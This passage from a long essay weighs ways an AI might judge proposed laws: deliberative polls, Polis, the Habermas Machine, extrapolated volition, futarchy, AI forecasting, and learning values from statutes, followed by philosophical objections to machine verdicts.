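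For *America in One Room*, Fishkin and his colleagues brought 523 registered voters from across the United States to a hotel near Dallas for a long weekend in September 2019. The voters discussed immigration, the economy, health care, foreign policy and the environment. A control group of 844 people stayed at home and answered the same questionnaires.

Some opinions changed a lot. Republican support for making undocumented immigrants return home before they could apply to enter legally fell from 79 to 40 per cent, and Democratic support for giving every newborn a government bond fell from 62 to 21 per cent. Fishkin, Siu and colleagues report in *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (2021) that the parties moved closer together on most of the proposals where they had been furthest apart. Affective polarisation, the gap between a person's warmth towards their own party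 and towards the other, also shrank. The control group did not change in the same way, so the event probably caused these shifts.

Whether such changes last is less clear. In *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* (2024), Fishkin and colleagues compared the two groups again about a year later and found differences in both how they intended to vote and how they voted. They attribute this to a lasting rise in political engagement, but a machine that judges bills would need the opinions on policy to last too. However, a well-considered view might fade because the person went back to partisan news, and a defender of considered judgement could then reasonably prefer the view held just after deliberation.

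It is harder still to show that the new opinions are better. Fishkin cites balanced materials and gains in knowledge as evidence. *A Different Take on the Deliberative Poll* (2005), by Sturgis, Roberts and Allum, tested whether people's answers to related questions fit together more closely after deliberation, as they should if people have thought an issue through. It found only patchy evidence of this in data from several British deliberative polls. In *When Does Deliberation Begin?* (2003), Goodin and Simon Niemeyer followed an Australian citizens' jury on the future of a road through a rainforest. Jurors changed their minds more while absorbing information than while discussing it. One small jury is weak evidence, but if the pattern is general, the people who write the briefing have more influence than the moderators.

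Considered judgements are also expensive to collect. *America in One Room* covered 47 proposals and required flights, hotel rooms and moderators for more than 500 people. Legislatures consider thousands of bills a year. An AI could learn from the few proposals that a sample of people had discussed and extrapolate to the rest, but most of its verdicts would then be predictions of considered judgements that nobody had formed.

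### Polis and the Uber case in Taiwan

Polis is open-source software that gathers opinions from any number of people at once. Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues explain how it works in *Polis: Scaling Deliberation by Mapping High Dimensional Opinion Spaces* (2021). An organiser poses a question and supplies a few short starting statements. Each participant sees one statement at a time and agrees, disagrees or passes. Participants can add their own statements for others to vote on, but they cannot reply to anyone, so they have little opportunity to quarrel.

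The software treats the votes as a table with a row for each person and a column for each statement. An agreement counts as 1, a disagreement as −1 and a pass as 0. A standard technique, principal component analysis, reduces the table to the two dimensions along which people differ most, so that people who vote alike appear close together on a map. A clustering algorithm then divides them into a handful of groups, without anyone having to say which party or camp they belong to.

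To find statements with support across groups, the software estimates the chance that a member of each group agrees with a statement, as

(agreements + 1) / (votes + 2)

and multiplies the results for all the groups. The added numbers keep a statement with only two or three votes from scoring near 0 or 1. Suppose 600 residents of the town form one group and 400 form another. "Close the centre to cars" wins 95 per cent of the larger group and 25 per cent of the smaller, and "close it on Saturdays" wins 62 per cent of each. The first has more support overall, 67 per cent against 62. But its score is about 0.95 × 0.25 = 0.24, while the second scores 0.62 × 0.62 = 0.38, so the Saturday closure ranks higher. The rule is built to favour compromise.

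The best-known use of Polis concerned Uber, the ride-hailing company, which had entered Taiwan in 2013 and clashed with taxi drivers and regulators. In 2015 vTaiwan, a consultation process that volunteer programmers ran with the government, put the dispute on Polis. About two thousand people voted. At first they divided into supporters and opponents of Uber. As participants wrote new statements to win wider support, it emerged that the two sides agreed on much, including that drivers should carry proper insurance and that taxis should offer better service. Officials, Uber and taxi representatives then discussed these points at a livestreamed meeting.

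In 2016 the government changed its rules to create a new class of taxi that did not have to be yellow and that passengers could book through an app. The dispute continued. Parliament raised the fines for unlicensed services, and Uber suspended its operations for about two months in early 2017, then returned by working with car rental companies. Still, the consultation had a visible effect on the law. By 2018 vTaiwan had taken up 26 issues, and its organisers reported that the government had taken some action on about 80 per cent of them.

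The two thousand people who took part were volunteers, and they were a tiny part of a population of 23 million. Links circulated online, so the process probably missed many people who spent little time there, including older taxi drivers.

A larger exercise took place in Bowling Green, Kentucky, in February and March 2025, when the local government asked residents what the area should be like in 25 years. On Polis, 7,890 people cast more than a million votes on nearly 4,000 statements, and Jigsaw, a unit of Google, used language models to sort and summarise the results. Turnout was about a tenth of the city's population, which is remarkably high for a local consultation. The other nine-tenths did not take part, and because participation was voluntary and anonymous, it is difficult to say how they differed from those who did. More than half the statements won at least 80 per cent agreement.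 This may show hidden unity, but participants gave up nothing by agreeing and did not have to choose between a new park and lower taxes.

Polis itself did not produce considered judgements in Fishkin's sense in either case. Participants received no balanced briefing and heard from no experts. They did see what others thought, which is more than most polls offer, and in Taiwan the face-to-face meeting supplied some of what Polis lacked. An AI that learned from Polis votes alone would mostly learn which raw opinions have support in more than one camp.

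### The Habermas Machine

The AI laboratory Google DeepMind built a system that tries to write such statements itself. It is called the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who held that a decision's legitimacy comes from free and reasoned discussion among those it affects. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues describe the system in *AI Can Help Humans Find Common Ground in Democratic Deliberation* (2024).

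Participants work in groups, typically of five. Each person privately writes an opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age. A language model uses these opinions to draft a batch of possible group statements. A reward model trained on earlier participants' ratings then predicts how each member would rank the drafts. The system uses a voting rule to combine the predicted rankings and shows the group the winning statement. Members write criticisms of it, the language model uses these to draft revised statements, and the system again selects the one it predicts the group will prefer. Finally, the members themselves choose between the statements.

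The experiments involved 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. To compare the machine with people, the researchers had human mediators write statements from the same opinions and paid them a bonus for statements that the group liked. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56 per cent of the time, and rated the machine's statements as clearer, more informative and less biased. Agreement within groups rose by about eight percentage points after the process. The researchers found similar results in a virtual citizens' assembly of 200 people recruited to resemble the British population.

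A 56 to 44 lead is modest, and the human mediators were not professionals. The more serious limitation for judging laws is that the experiment measured which statement people liked. A group can endorse a fluent statement that rests on a mistake all its members share, and Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that the system does not check facts. The members also respond to a text instead of speaking to each other, so they cannot question the person who disagrees with them. This is a large departure from what Habermas had in mind, although it also prevents confident speakers from dominating the group. A participant who understood the system might also write opinions to steer it.

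People may also be reluctant to take part. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, in *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation* (2025), surveyed 1,850 people in Germany and found that they were less willing to join a deliberation run by AI than one run by humans, and expected it to be of lower quality. People with a favourable view of AI were less put off. If this is also true of real assemblies, AI mediation would add a new form of self-selection, in which people who distrust AI stay away.

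The system's output is also not a verdict on a bill. If five residents discussed the car ban, the system might well propose closing the centre to cars on Saturdays and letting deliveries through. That could be a better idea than the bill, but the council would still need to know whether to pass the bill as written.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

A deliberative poll gives people a weekend to think. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, a 2004 essay by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, removes that limit. It proposes that a very powerful AI should act on what humanity would want if people "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had grown up further together.

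He begins with a man who must choose between two boxes, one of which contains a diamond he wants. The man asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B, so someone who knew this and wanted to help would give him box B. An AI would apply the same reasoning to far harder cases by modelling how each person's wishes would change with more knowledge and reflection. It would act only where the resulting wishes strongly agreed and it could predict them confidently.

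This view takes Harsanyi's idea of true preferences about as far as it can go. It also has an answer to the worry about filtering, since people's better-informed selves would decide which of their present wishes to discard. If the Californians of 1879 would have dropped their support for Chinese exclusion after learning enough about the people they were excluding, the AI would classify the law as bad even though nearly every voter had approved of it. But they might not have dropped it. Some people might stay malicious however much they knew, and idealised people might disagree about as much as real ones do.

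The more basic objection is that nobody could check the answer. KFF could tell people the true size of the aid budget and ask them again, but no one can ask a person who has thought for a thousand years. If the AI's verdict on a law matched present opinion, the extrapolation would add little. If the verdict were shocking, people could not tell whether the AI had made an error or found something they would come to accept. The AI could offer reasons, but a sufficiently capable system might also persuade people of falsehoods.

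Yudkowsky saw the problem with his proposal, and later wrote that nobody should try to build the proposal into a first advanced AI. He had also considered giving a human a last look at the outcome, with the power to veto it but not to change it. A veto might stop a disaster, but whoever held it would judge with the knowledge and prejudices of their own time. A judge chosen by California's voters in 1879, for example, would probably have vetoed a verdict against excluding Chinese immigrants.

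## The view that laws should be judged by their effects or by existing law

An AI that extrapolated humanity's volition would still judge laws by people's opinions, but it would use the opinions they would hold under ideal conditions. Under two other proposals, the AI would not consider opinions about a bill at all. In one, it would judge the bill by its likely effects, and in the other, by how well the bill fits a society's existing laws.

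### Futarchy

A vote on a bill reflects both what people want and whether they think the bill would achieve it. In *Shall We Vote on Values, But Bet on Beliefs?* (2007), the economist Robin Hanson proposes futarchy, a form of government that separates the two. Citizens elect representatives who define a measure of national welfare. Anyone may then bet on how high the measure will be if a proposed law passes and if it does not. The law takes effect when the bets clearly favour it.

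The simplest measure he considers is an average of the square root of GDP over all future years, with later years counting for less. Representatives could add lifespan, leisure, environmental quality or happiness. A car ban in one town would barely change a national measure, so he suggests that small decisions use local measures, under a general policy that the national markets have approved.

Suppose the town adopts an index between 0 and 1 that combines several such measures, and will publish its value three years from now. An exchange lists two kinds of share, each paying the index's published value in dollars. Trades in closure shares count only if the centre closes to cars, and trades in open-road shares count only if it stays open. The exchange cancels the other trades and returns the money.

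Closure shares trade at 62 cents. A resident who thinks the index would reach 0.70 after a closure buys 100 of them for $62. If the roads stay open, she gets her $62 back. If the centre closes and the index reaches 0.70, she receives $70, a gain of $8. If it reaches only 0.55, she loses $7. Because she can gain or lose money only if the centre closes, the price should settle at what traders expect the index to be after a closure. If open-road shares trade at 58 cents, traders expect the closure to add 0.04 to the index, and the bill becomes law.

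Hanson also wants a margin for noise. In one version he sketches, the gap between the two prices must average at least twice the gap between buying and selling offers in each of two consecutive weeks. If buying and selling offers are one cent apart, a four-cent gap between the two prices would meet this requirement.

He trusts bettors because a market pays people to correct a wrong price. He cites a comparison in which betting markets predicted US presidential elections better than major polls 451 times out of 596. Most traders in such markets were as biased as anyone and expected their favourite to win. But the traders who set the prices, by making offers for others to accept, invested twice as much as the rest and made a sixth as many errors.

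A market gives some people more say than others, which people who believe in equal authority would reject in a vote. Under futarchy, this inequality applies only to questions of fact. Hanson adds that rich people who bet without good information would lose their money, and that the rules could limit how much anyone may bet.

### When prices mislead

The most debated objection is that the two prices may differ for reasons unrelated to the law. Suppose the council makes the decision itself and treats the prices as advice. When it decides, it will know whether the town's largest employer is staying, but the traders do not know this when they trade. If the employer stays, the index will be 0.70 with open roads and 0.68 with a closure. If the employer leaves, it will be 0.50 with open roads and 0.48 with a closure. The closure therefore lowers the index by 0.02 either way. But if traders expect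 the council to risk a closure only when the employer stays, closure shares are worth 68 cents and open-road shares 50 cents, so the harmful bill appears to raise the index by 0.18.

Hanson raised this problem himself and suggested that either people with inside information should trade, so that prices reflect what they know, or prices should determine the decision automatically. In both cases, the decision should come within a short, announced period, so that traders don't have to guess what somebody might learn later.

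The pseudonymous blogger Dynomight, in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* (2025), argues that automatic decisions do not solve the problem, using an example with two coins. Coin A lands heads 60 per cent of the time. Coin B either always lands heads (a 59 per cent chance) or always lands tails (a 41 per cent chance). The organisers will flip whichever coin has the higher share price, pay a dollar a share if it lands heads, and cancel all trades in the other coin. Coin A is the better choice for anyone who knows only these odds. But a buyer of B shares expects other traders to find out which kind of coin B is. If it always lands heads, they will bid the price up and she will collect a dollar. If it always lands tails, the price will collapse, the organisers will flip A, and she will get her money back. She should therefore pay more for B than for A, perhaps close to a dollar.

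Bolton Bailey tried this with real traders, and revealed the nature of coin B a day before the market closed. Traders first bid B far above A, as Dynomight had predicted, but the prices were right by the close. Dynomight replied that if the closing time were random, the prices could be wrong up to the decision. Hanson, in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, agrees, but points out that the bias arises only if traders set a price, then new information arrives, and then somebody decides. A legislature can avoid that order by fixing the day of its decision. If it does not know when it will want to decide, it can hold a market at each step with "wait" as one of the options.

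In another post, *Decision Selection Bias*, Hanson suggests that a futarchy should also randomly reject about 5 per cent of the proposals it would otherwise adopt. Traders could then estimate what happens without a law from rejections that nobody's hidden knowledge caused. The town would lose those laws, and the method would correct only the price for not adopting a law. The two writers agree more than their titles suggest. Dynomight accepts that the flaw can be fixed, though with drawbacks, and wants more conditional markets as one piece of evidence among others. Hanson wants laboratory experiments because theory is limited in how well it can predict traders' behaviour.

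Cancelling trades also gives well-informed traders a way to manipulate the decision. *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) cites a result by Othman and Sandholm that, in certain decision markets, a trader with full information and no stake in the outcome can profit by causing the worse choice. Suppose she knows that the index would be 0.70 after a closure and 0.72 without one, while closure shares trade at 50 cents and open-road shares at 71. She buys closure shares until they reach 70 cents, then sells open-road shares until they fall to 69. The centre closes because closure shares now have the higher price. She profits on those shares, and the exchange cancels her open-road trades, so she loses no money on them.

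### Thin markets and bad measures

A market with few traders has erratic prices, and one careless bet could pass a bill. Hanson answers that a market which decides something important will attract more traders. If moving the price were cheap, people on both sides of the issue would pay to move it, and their trades would make the market larger. If only one side had money, speculators would profit by betting against that side. He cites laboratory experiments in which attempts at manipulation did not make prices less accurate. His answer is plausible for a national tax reform, but less so for a town bill that a few hundred people care about or for the thousands of minor bills that a legislature considers each year.

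The objection that the measure may be wrong is harder to answer. Traders will favour any law that raises the measured figure, even if it does so only by exploiting an error in the measure. Hanson mentions the proverbial Soviet factory that was rewarded for the weight of its nails and made a few enormous ones. He replies that businesses manage similar problems when they decide what to pay managers for, and that anyone who recommends policies because they raise GDP already runs the same risk. He also thinks a measure can include things that are hard to count. For instance, independent commissions could rate the beauty and comfort of city centres, and a city's index could include the median rating.

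He also proposes safeguards. Representatives could give violations of rights a large negative weight, and courts could strike down laws that breach a constitution. If a measure of welfare turned out to have a loophole, another market could veto a law if its traders predicted that the law would lower welfare as representatives would define it a year later.

These answers depend heavily on the people who write the measure. Suppose the town's index has only two parts, the pleasantness of the centre and the shops' takings. Every trader agrees that a closure would raise the first by 0.30 and lower the second by 0.05. If pleasantness makes up 10 per cent of the index, the closure lowers the total by 0.015 and the bill fails. At 20 per cent, it raises the total by 0.02 and the bill passes. Residents who disagree about the closure would soon argue about the percentage instead. Hanson discusses the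 extreme case, in which representatives write a particular road into the definition of welfare. He suggests that courts might forbid this, and that if they failed, the country would return to something like ordinary democracy.

The Chinese Exclusion Act shows how futarchy might help even with a crude measure of success. The business owners who foresaw the Act's economic damage had few votes, but in a betting market they could have backed their warning with money. If other traders had come to agree, futarchy would have rejected the Act even with a measure as simple as GDP. But it would have done so for the wrong reason, and would have approved the Act if excluding people had made the West richer.

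### How well AI systems forecast

Futarchy does not require human traders, so an AI could trade in the market. It could also estimate the index directly, with and without the law, instead of using a market. In either case, its judgment of the law would depend on how well it forecasts.

AI systems forecast far better than they did in 2025. The forecasting platform Metaculus regularly compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI systems, or bots. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the professionals led by 0.26 points a question. If the teams were equally good, luck alone would produce a gap at least that large about 94 per cent of the time. The professionals had led by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026. Four of the ten professionals still beat every bot. A team of all 274 bots did worse than the team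 of ten, finishing 12 points behind the professionals.

The Metaculus Cup is a separate contest, open to people and machines. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that a bot was leading the summer contest on 20 August, with a person second. Bots held five of the top ten places at the time of writing. A year earlier, de Neufville, a forecaster, had written that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters.

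ForecastBench, which compares AI systems with superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting contests), provides similar evidence. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026) concludes what its title states. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) examines the questions for which forecasters had received the current price from a prediction market. Of the forecasters with enough settled questions, 442 did worse than the price they had received, and none clearly beat it after a correction for the number of tests. Parity on those questions may therefore be partly due to market prices that both the AI systems and the superforecasters could see, and a new bill would usually have no such price.

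All these contests score forecasts of events. A typical question is how many cars Tesla will deliver in a quarter. Once the number is known, anyone can work out how far off each forecast was. Over hundreds of questions, luck mostly evens out.

Forecasting a law's effect requires predicting what will happen with the law and what would happen without it, and only one of these predictions can be checked. Suppose an AI predicts an index of 0.62 if a town closes the roads in its centre and 0.58 if it doesn't. The town closes them and the index comes out at 0.60. The AI's prediction for the closure was 0.02 too high, but nobody can observe what the index would have been with the roads open. If it would have been 0.55, the closure helped more than the AI expected, and if it would have been 0.63, the closure did harm. The AI could forecast the index very accurately for years in towns that close their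 roads and still be wrong about whether closures help.

Researchers can estimate what would have happened under the other choice by comparing similar places, as Long and colleagues did with western counties. That is slow, and careful studies disagree. Hanson's random rejections would make scoring easier. If a state let an AI choose 200 towns for closures and then exempted ten of them at random, comparing those ten with the other 190 would show roughly whether the closures helped. Few legislatures would agree to this, and it would work only for policies that many places could adopt separately. Success in forecasting contests is a good reason to consult an AI about a bill's effects, but it doesn't show that the AI can tell which effects are due to the bill.

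### Law as a record of values

The other proposal, made by Nay and Daily (2022) in *Aligning Artificial Intelligence with Humans through Public Policy*, is for AI systems to learn human values from statutes, regulations and court decisions. They argue that anyone who collects values from a survey has to defend the choice of respondents and questions, and the method of combining the answers. A democracy already has an accepted way of making these choices, and its laws are the result. Laws also cover an enormous range of situations, since the US federal government alone produces about a million pages of bills and regulations a year.

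Nay (2023), in *Large Language Models as Corporate Lobbyists*, ranks legislation above polls as evidence of what citizens believe. Pollsters ask only about prominent issues, and the answers depend heavily on wording and sampling. Legislators have a reason to judge public opinion accurately, because they can lose their seats if they don't. Laws can also reveal how people weigh risks. A ban on using a phone while driving, for example, suggests that legislators think the danger of a crash outweighs the convenience of a call. Court decisions explain how general principles apply to particular cases.

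Nay mainly aims to teach AI systems how to behave, so using the same material to judge new bills goes further than he does. For example, a system trained on many towns' traffic laws, nearly all of which exempt disabled drivers, might give a lower rating to a bill that did not.

### Testing a language model as a lobbyist

Learning from law requires a model that understands legal texts, and in early 2023 it was unclear how well language models understood them. Nay tested them on a lobbyist's task, deciding whether a bill matters to a company. The model received the title, official summary and subjects of a bill in the US Congress, along with a company's description of its business from its annual filing. It had to answer yes or no, explain its reasoning and state its confidence from 0 to 100.

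The correct answer was no for 70.9 per cent of the 485 pairs of bills and companies, so a program that always answered no would have scored 70.9 per cent. OpenAI's text-davinci-003, released in November 2022, scored 75.1 per cent, about 20 more correct answers than that program would have given. Its predecessor, text-davinci-002, scored 52.2 per cent. Nay calls the correct answers "ground truth" but does not say who decided them.

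He also describes the newer model as relatively well calibrated, which seems generous. Its confidence was above 90 in 433 of the 485 cases, but it was right in only 79 per cent of those. Its confidence was still somewhat informative, because it was right in only about 40 per cent of the other 52 cases.

These results are now mainly of historical interest. Current models are much more capable, and the jump between two versions of the same model already suggested rapid improvement. The test also measured relevance to a company, and a bill can be highly relevant whether it is good or bad.

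In another part of the experiment, which bears more directly on judging laws, Nay had the model write to a bill's sponsor on a company's behalf whenever it considered the bill relevant. One such bill, relevant to the drug maker Alkermes, would have made Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people, negotiate drug prices. The model's first letter warmly supported the bill. Nay then told the model that the company wanted to maximise its profits and generally did not want regulation. The new letter asked that negotiators take the cost of research into account, which was closer to what a lobbyist for Alkermes would want. The model had the same facts about the bill both times, and Nay had asked it from the start to seek changes that would benefit the company. But its letter suited the company only after he spelled out what the company wanted.

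### Past injustice, lobbying and change

Laws passed through an agreed procedure may still be unjust. In 1904, Congress made Chinese exclusion permanent. A machine that learned values from federal statutes that year would have found exclusion among the most firmly recorded values, and it might have given a bill to admit Chinese workers a lower rating for departing from it.

Nay and Daily concede that policy-making is imperfect and that many important values never become law, but they answer that policy-making may still be the best source available. Legislatures also correct their mistakes, and a machine that keeps learning would pick up the corrections, although exclusion took 61 years to correct.

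Lobbying raises a similar difficulty, because a law may reflect what a well-funded group wanted. Nay's point that legislators risk their seats is a fair reply when voters are paying attention, but it is weaker for a technical clause that few people read or a rule against people most voters dislike. The members of Congress who tried to keep hippies off food stamps, for example, were unlikely to lose an election over it.

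Nay worries more about future lobbying by AI. He thinks cheap AI lobbyists might help charities and individual citizens compete with large companies. But companies also have a reason to reduce human oversight of their automated lobbying, and the law could slowly drift away from what citizens want, even if no AI intended it. AI systems that learned their values from law would then learn the distortion too.

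Most bills are meant to change the law, so a machine that rewarded agreement with existing law would tend to favour leaving things as they are. It could do better where one law outranks another. In 1973 the Supreme Court struck down the food stamp rule as unconstitutional, and a machine that had learned constitutional law might flag a similar bill. But no higher law determines whether the town should close its centre to cars. Legislators' past choices can show that a closure would be unusual, but most reforms are unusual, whether good or bad.

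Nay would not regard this as a failure, because he thinks that people should write the laws, that AI should learn from them, and that we should "stop short of AI making law". If an AI's verdicts shaped new statutes, later AIs would learn partly from those verdicts, and the law would no longer be independent evidence of what people value.

Both proposals still need a source of values. Under futarchy, values come from the voters, whose representatives define the measure of welfare. The California electorate of 1879 might have chosen a measure that gave Chinese residents no weight, and accurate markets would then have identified the laws that did best on that measure. Under Nay's proposal, values come from past legislatures and courts, and so partly from the people who could vote at the time.

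## The view that no machine should give the verdict

A machine would judge laws differently depending on whether it learned from votes, considered judgements, forecasts or old statutes. Some people object to a machine judging laws at all, whatever it learns from. They may think that no number of facts about what people want can show that a law is good, that a machine has no standing to decide, or that a single score leaves out too much of what people value.

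### From "is" to "ought"

In 1740, in the third book of *A Treatise of Human Nature*, the Scottish philosopher David Hume remarked that writers on morality begin with statements about what is the case and then slip, without explanation, into statements about what ought to be. He wanted them to give a reason for the step. For the town's bill, the argument he would have queried is short:

- Most residents want the centre closed to cars.
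- Therefore, closing it is good.

The first line could be true and the second false, so the argument needs another premise, such as "whatever most residents want is good". A survey can't establish that premise. If 80 per cent of residents agreed with it, that would be one more fact about what residents think, and the pollster would need the same premise again to conclude anything from it.

A moral relativist, who thinks that moral claims are true or false only relative to a society's standards, may make the premise true by definition. In the simplest version, "good" means "approved of by this society". She then has to say which society she means, since the town may want a closure that the surrounding county opposes. She also has to accept that the few Californians who voted against Chinese exclusion in 1879 were wrong because they were outnumbered. Many relativists avoid this by distinguishing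 a society's standards from its members' opinions about a particular law. Americans at the time professed that all men had equal rights, and by that standard exclusion could be wrong even though nearly every voter wanted it. But a machine would then have to learn the standard and work out what it implies, and it would need more than a count of votes to do that.

A moral realist thinks that a law is good or bad whatever anyone believes, so she rejects the premise. She may accept a weaker one, that what most residents want is usually good, which would make approval a kind of evidence. To test that, she would have to compare what past majorities wanted with the laws that were actually good, and she would need a way to identify those laws without asking the majority. Such a check can work if a more reliable test is available. Doctors, for example, rely on a cheap blood test after checking it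 against a more reliable but more expensive one.

A proceduralist thinks that a fair procedure gives a decision its authority. She claims that the town ought to do what its residents choose in a fair vote, not that the closure is good. Her claim applies only once the residents have voted, so data about what they want, or how they would vote, cannot replace the vote.

Gabriel points out that developers who have an AI infer values from human data still have to decide which data to use and whether to leave out the behaviour of plainly unethical people. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* similarly objects that research on using AI to combine opinions rests on strong but often unstated assumptions about how democracy works.

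Hume's point is correct, but it applies to people as much as to machines. A councillor who votes for the closure because of a poll relies on the same hidden premise. Someone who judges the bill by its effects also needs a moral premise, perhaps that cleaner air is worth some lost trade. So the argument does not show that a machine must not judge laws. The builders can state their premise and let other people dispute it, but they can't claim to have avoided taking a moral position.

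Some philosophers deny that the gap between "is" and "ought" is as wide as Hume thought. In 1964 John Searle argued step by step from the fact that Jones says to Smith, "I hereby promise to pay you, Smith, five dollars", to the conclusion that Jones ought to pay. Critics answer that the argument works only for someone who already accepts that people should keep promises. Whoever is right, the example helps explain why a vote might matter in a way that an opinion does not. Jones owes the money because he promised. If a machine had correctly predicted that he would promise if Smith asked, but Smith had never asked, Jones would owe nothing.

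### A forecast of a vote is not a vote

Suppose a model can predict the town's referendum exactly. It forecasts 550 votes for the closure and 450 against, so the council cancels the referendum and closes the centre. Residents get the result they would have voted for, but opponents can complain that they had no campaign in which to win over the 51 voters they needed. They also can't check the forecast, because the council cancelled the only vote that would have tested it. If they blame the council, its members can reply that they were just following the model.

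Stone and Mittelstadt, in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (2024), ask what entitles the people who control an automated system to make decisions with it. They argue that theorists who raise this question often confuse legitimacy with public acceptance, or with other merits such as accuracy, fairness, expertise or efficiency. The town's forecast was accurate and cheap, and residents might like it, but none of this shows that the council was entitled to cancel the vote.

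Many people already accept the idea of AI in government. Lechterman, in *The Perfect Politician*, cites a 2021 survey by IE University in Spain in which 51 per cent of Europeans supported replacing at least some politicians with AI. More than 75 per cent of Chinese respondents agreed, as did 40 per cent of Americans and 31 per cent of Britons. A proceduralist would say that a referendum might authorise rule by AI but these survey answers do not, just as a poll about the car ban does not close a road.

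The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich titled a chapter *Should We Automate Democracy?*, and the answer depends on what democracy is for. Lechterman tests the usual defences of democracy by imagining an "algocrat", an AI that has read everything ever digitised and governs by its own judgement of justice and the common good. It would know citizens' preferences but decide for itself which ones deserve weight. Some philosophers value democracy only because it tends to produce good results, such as peace, prosperity and respect for rights. Lechterman argues that if the algocrat reliably did better, these philosophers would have to accept a moral obligation to hand it power.

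Other philosophers value democracy because it gives citizens equal authority. Lechterman doubts that this rules out the algocrat, because it would not live among the citizens or enjoy privileges at their expense. He then considers the argument from self-determination, which holds that people have an interest in seeing the laws they live under as their own work. They may feel alienated from laws they had no part in making, even if those laws serve them well. He concedes that it is unclear how much this interest matters, and that many people might give it up for a large reduction in injustice.

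Lechterman may dismiss the argument from equality too quickly. The machine would not live among the citizens, but the people who train and maintain it would. Somebody has to make Baum's three choices: whose views count, how to measure them and how to combine them. Whoever makes these choices for the town has more influence over its laws than any other resident. Equality is therefore a reason to object to any system that its makers can still alter, which includes every system now in use.

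A defender of AI judges can reply that advice does not replace a decision, since the council could publish the forecast and still hold the referendum. Legislators already listen to pollsters, economists and lobbyists, and nobody thinks this makes a vote void. *The democratic ethics of artificially intelligent polling* (2025) argues that detailed AI forecasts of elections could be good for democracy, and answers objections that such forecasts invade privacy and that polls keep voters from forming their own judgements. Gabriel's view also allows for an AI adviser. He thinks the main task is to find fair processes for choosing an AI's values when people disagree about morality, and a fair process could approve a machine that only advises.

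This answer works if the people being advised make the decision themselves. A busy councillor who always follows the machine's score has handed over the decision, even though she still casts the vote. A score can also decide a bill's fate before any vote. If a legislature receives thousands of bills and its staff read only the few hundred with the highest scores, the machine has in effect rejected the rest.

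Lazar and Manuali, in *Can LLMs advance democratic values?* (2024), would therefore keep language models well away from formal democratic decisions. They examine proposals to have models summarise what citizens say, combine their opinions, and stand in for voters by predicting their preferences. They worry that these uses could automate parts of democracy that are valuable in themselves, or displace fair and transparent ways of settling conflicts. They see more promise in the informal public sphere, where people look for information, organise and hold leaders to account. On their view, a resident could ask a chatbot to explain the car bill, but the council should not rely on a chatbot's tally of residents' opinions. This rule is stricter than one that lets models advise but not decide, and nobody has to guess how much attention councillors pay to the advice in order to apply it.

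### Why preferences may be too thin

Reward models and the Moral Machine's averaged weights both rely on the assumption that a person's preferences adequately reflect what that person values. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) use the name "preferentist" for the approach that combines this assumption with the idea that AI systems should satisfy people's preferences. They think this approach is mistaken, and that it is the dominant one in AI alignment (the work of making AI systems act according to human values).

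Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also object that people build their preferences out of reasons, which a record of their choices omits. Suppose two residents vote against the car ban. One thinks it unfair to a neighbour who can't walk far, and the other likes to park outside the bakery. If the council adds an exemption for disabled drivers, the first resident may change her mind, but the second will not. A model that learned only from their votes would have the same data on both. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want AI systems to learn concepts that both describe and evaluate, such as "unfair", and to learn how people apply them. A preferentist could reply that asking the residents to compare the ban with and without the exemption would reveal the difference. It would, but only if somebody had thought of testing the exemption.

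People may also be unable to rank some options. A resident can't decide between cleaner air and the survival of a market that has stood in the square for a century. If she were exactly indifferent, a ten-dollar tax rebate for closing the centre would lead her to choose closure. It doesn't, which suggests that she has no common measure for the two. A standard reward model has to give each option a single number, so it must treat one as better or both as equal. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recommend representations that can leave two options unranked, for example by giving each option several scores.

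A third difficulty is that choices reveal values only to someone who already assumes how people choose. The reward model's formula is a special case of the usual assumption, which is that the probability of choosing an option c is proportional to

e^(β × U(c))

where U(c) is the value the person expects from it and β measures how reliably people choose what they value. If β is zero they choose at random, and as β grows they pick the best option almost every time. The closure's lead of 0.2, fitted to the choices of the town's residents, assumes that β is 1. The same choices fit exactly as well if β is −1 and the closure is worth 0.2 less than open roads, which would mean that residents tend to choose what they like least. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a result by Armstrong and Mindermann that even a preference for simpler explanations can't rule out absurd readings of this kind. Nobody believes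 that people are perverse in this way, but the reason for rejecting the idea comes from what we already assume about people. The choices themselves are compatible with either reading.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that each AI system should follow standards suited to its social role, rather than follow preferences, and that everyone with a stake in the system should negotiate those standards. Many systems would follow different standards, instead of one system trying to satisfy humanity as a whole.

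On this view, systems that read bills would not give a general score for how good a law is. A system that summarises bills for councillors would follow something like a clerk's standard, leaving out nothing important and favouring no side. One that estimates costs would state its assumptions and give a range. The US Congressional Budget Office already estimates what bills will cost without making policy recommendations. A system that argues for taxi drivers could be as partisan as a human lobbyist, as long as everyone knew whom it worked for. By that standard, it was acceptable for the language model in Nay's experiment to write to a senator or representative on behalf of a drug company.

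A system that judges whether a bill is good would need its own standard for what makes a law good. People may never agree on that standard, but they might accept a narrower system, such as one that flags conflicts with the constitution.

Negotiation still requires deciding whose views count, and in California in 1882 the Chinese would probably have had no part in it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues favour contractualist approaches, which test whether each person affected by a rule could reasonably accept it, and Chinese workers had ample reason to reject exclusion. But deciding which objections are reasonable takes moral judgement, and in real negotiations among interest groups, bargaining power often determines the outcome instead.

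They also present their paper as a broad critical review rather than a decisive argument, and they accept that learning from preferences can work for narrow tasks where people are willing to trade one value against another. Choosing a food pantry for a donation is probably such a task, but judging any bill a legislature might consider is not.

### Drafting and summarising in 2025 and 2026

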